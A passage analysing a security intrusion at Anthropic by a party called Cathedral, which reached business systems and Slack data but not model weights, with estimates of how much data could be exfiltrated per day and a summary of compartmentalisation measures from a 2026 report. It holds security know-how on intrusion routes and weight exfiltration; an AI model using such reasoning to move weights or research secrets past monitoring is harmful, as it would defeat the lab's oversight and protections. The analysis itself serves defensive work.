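The intrusion is some evidence that separating weights from business systems works. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then turned to the outside tools, which led only to business data. But neither article mentions Cathedral trying to get from the business systems to the weights, so the intrusion doesn't show how well the barrier would have held.

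Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. That would be fast enough to stop the theft of a large model, because a thief sending one megabit a second could take only about 11 gigabytes in a day, or 1% of a one-terabyte model. But 11 gigabytes is enough for more than 100 adapters or a huge archive of chat messages.

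Some of the accessible Slack messages were about advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网. Neither article says whether they contained training hyperparameters, but researchers often discuss such settings in chat, and a message giving the best learning rate is only a few dozen bytes long. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to secrets of this kind and notes that someone can pass on certain research insights in a few lines of code or a short conversation.

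Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, splitting knowledge up so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. A company could start by limiting who can open its experiment tracker and its training team's chat channels. At the highest security levels, the measures include isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work. These would slow research a great deal, and for most companies, protecting a learning rate doesn't justify that.
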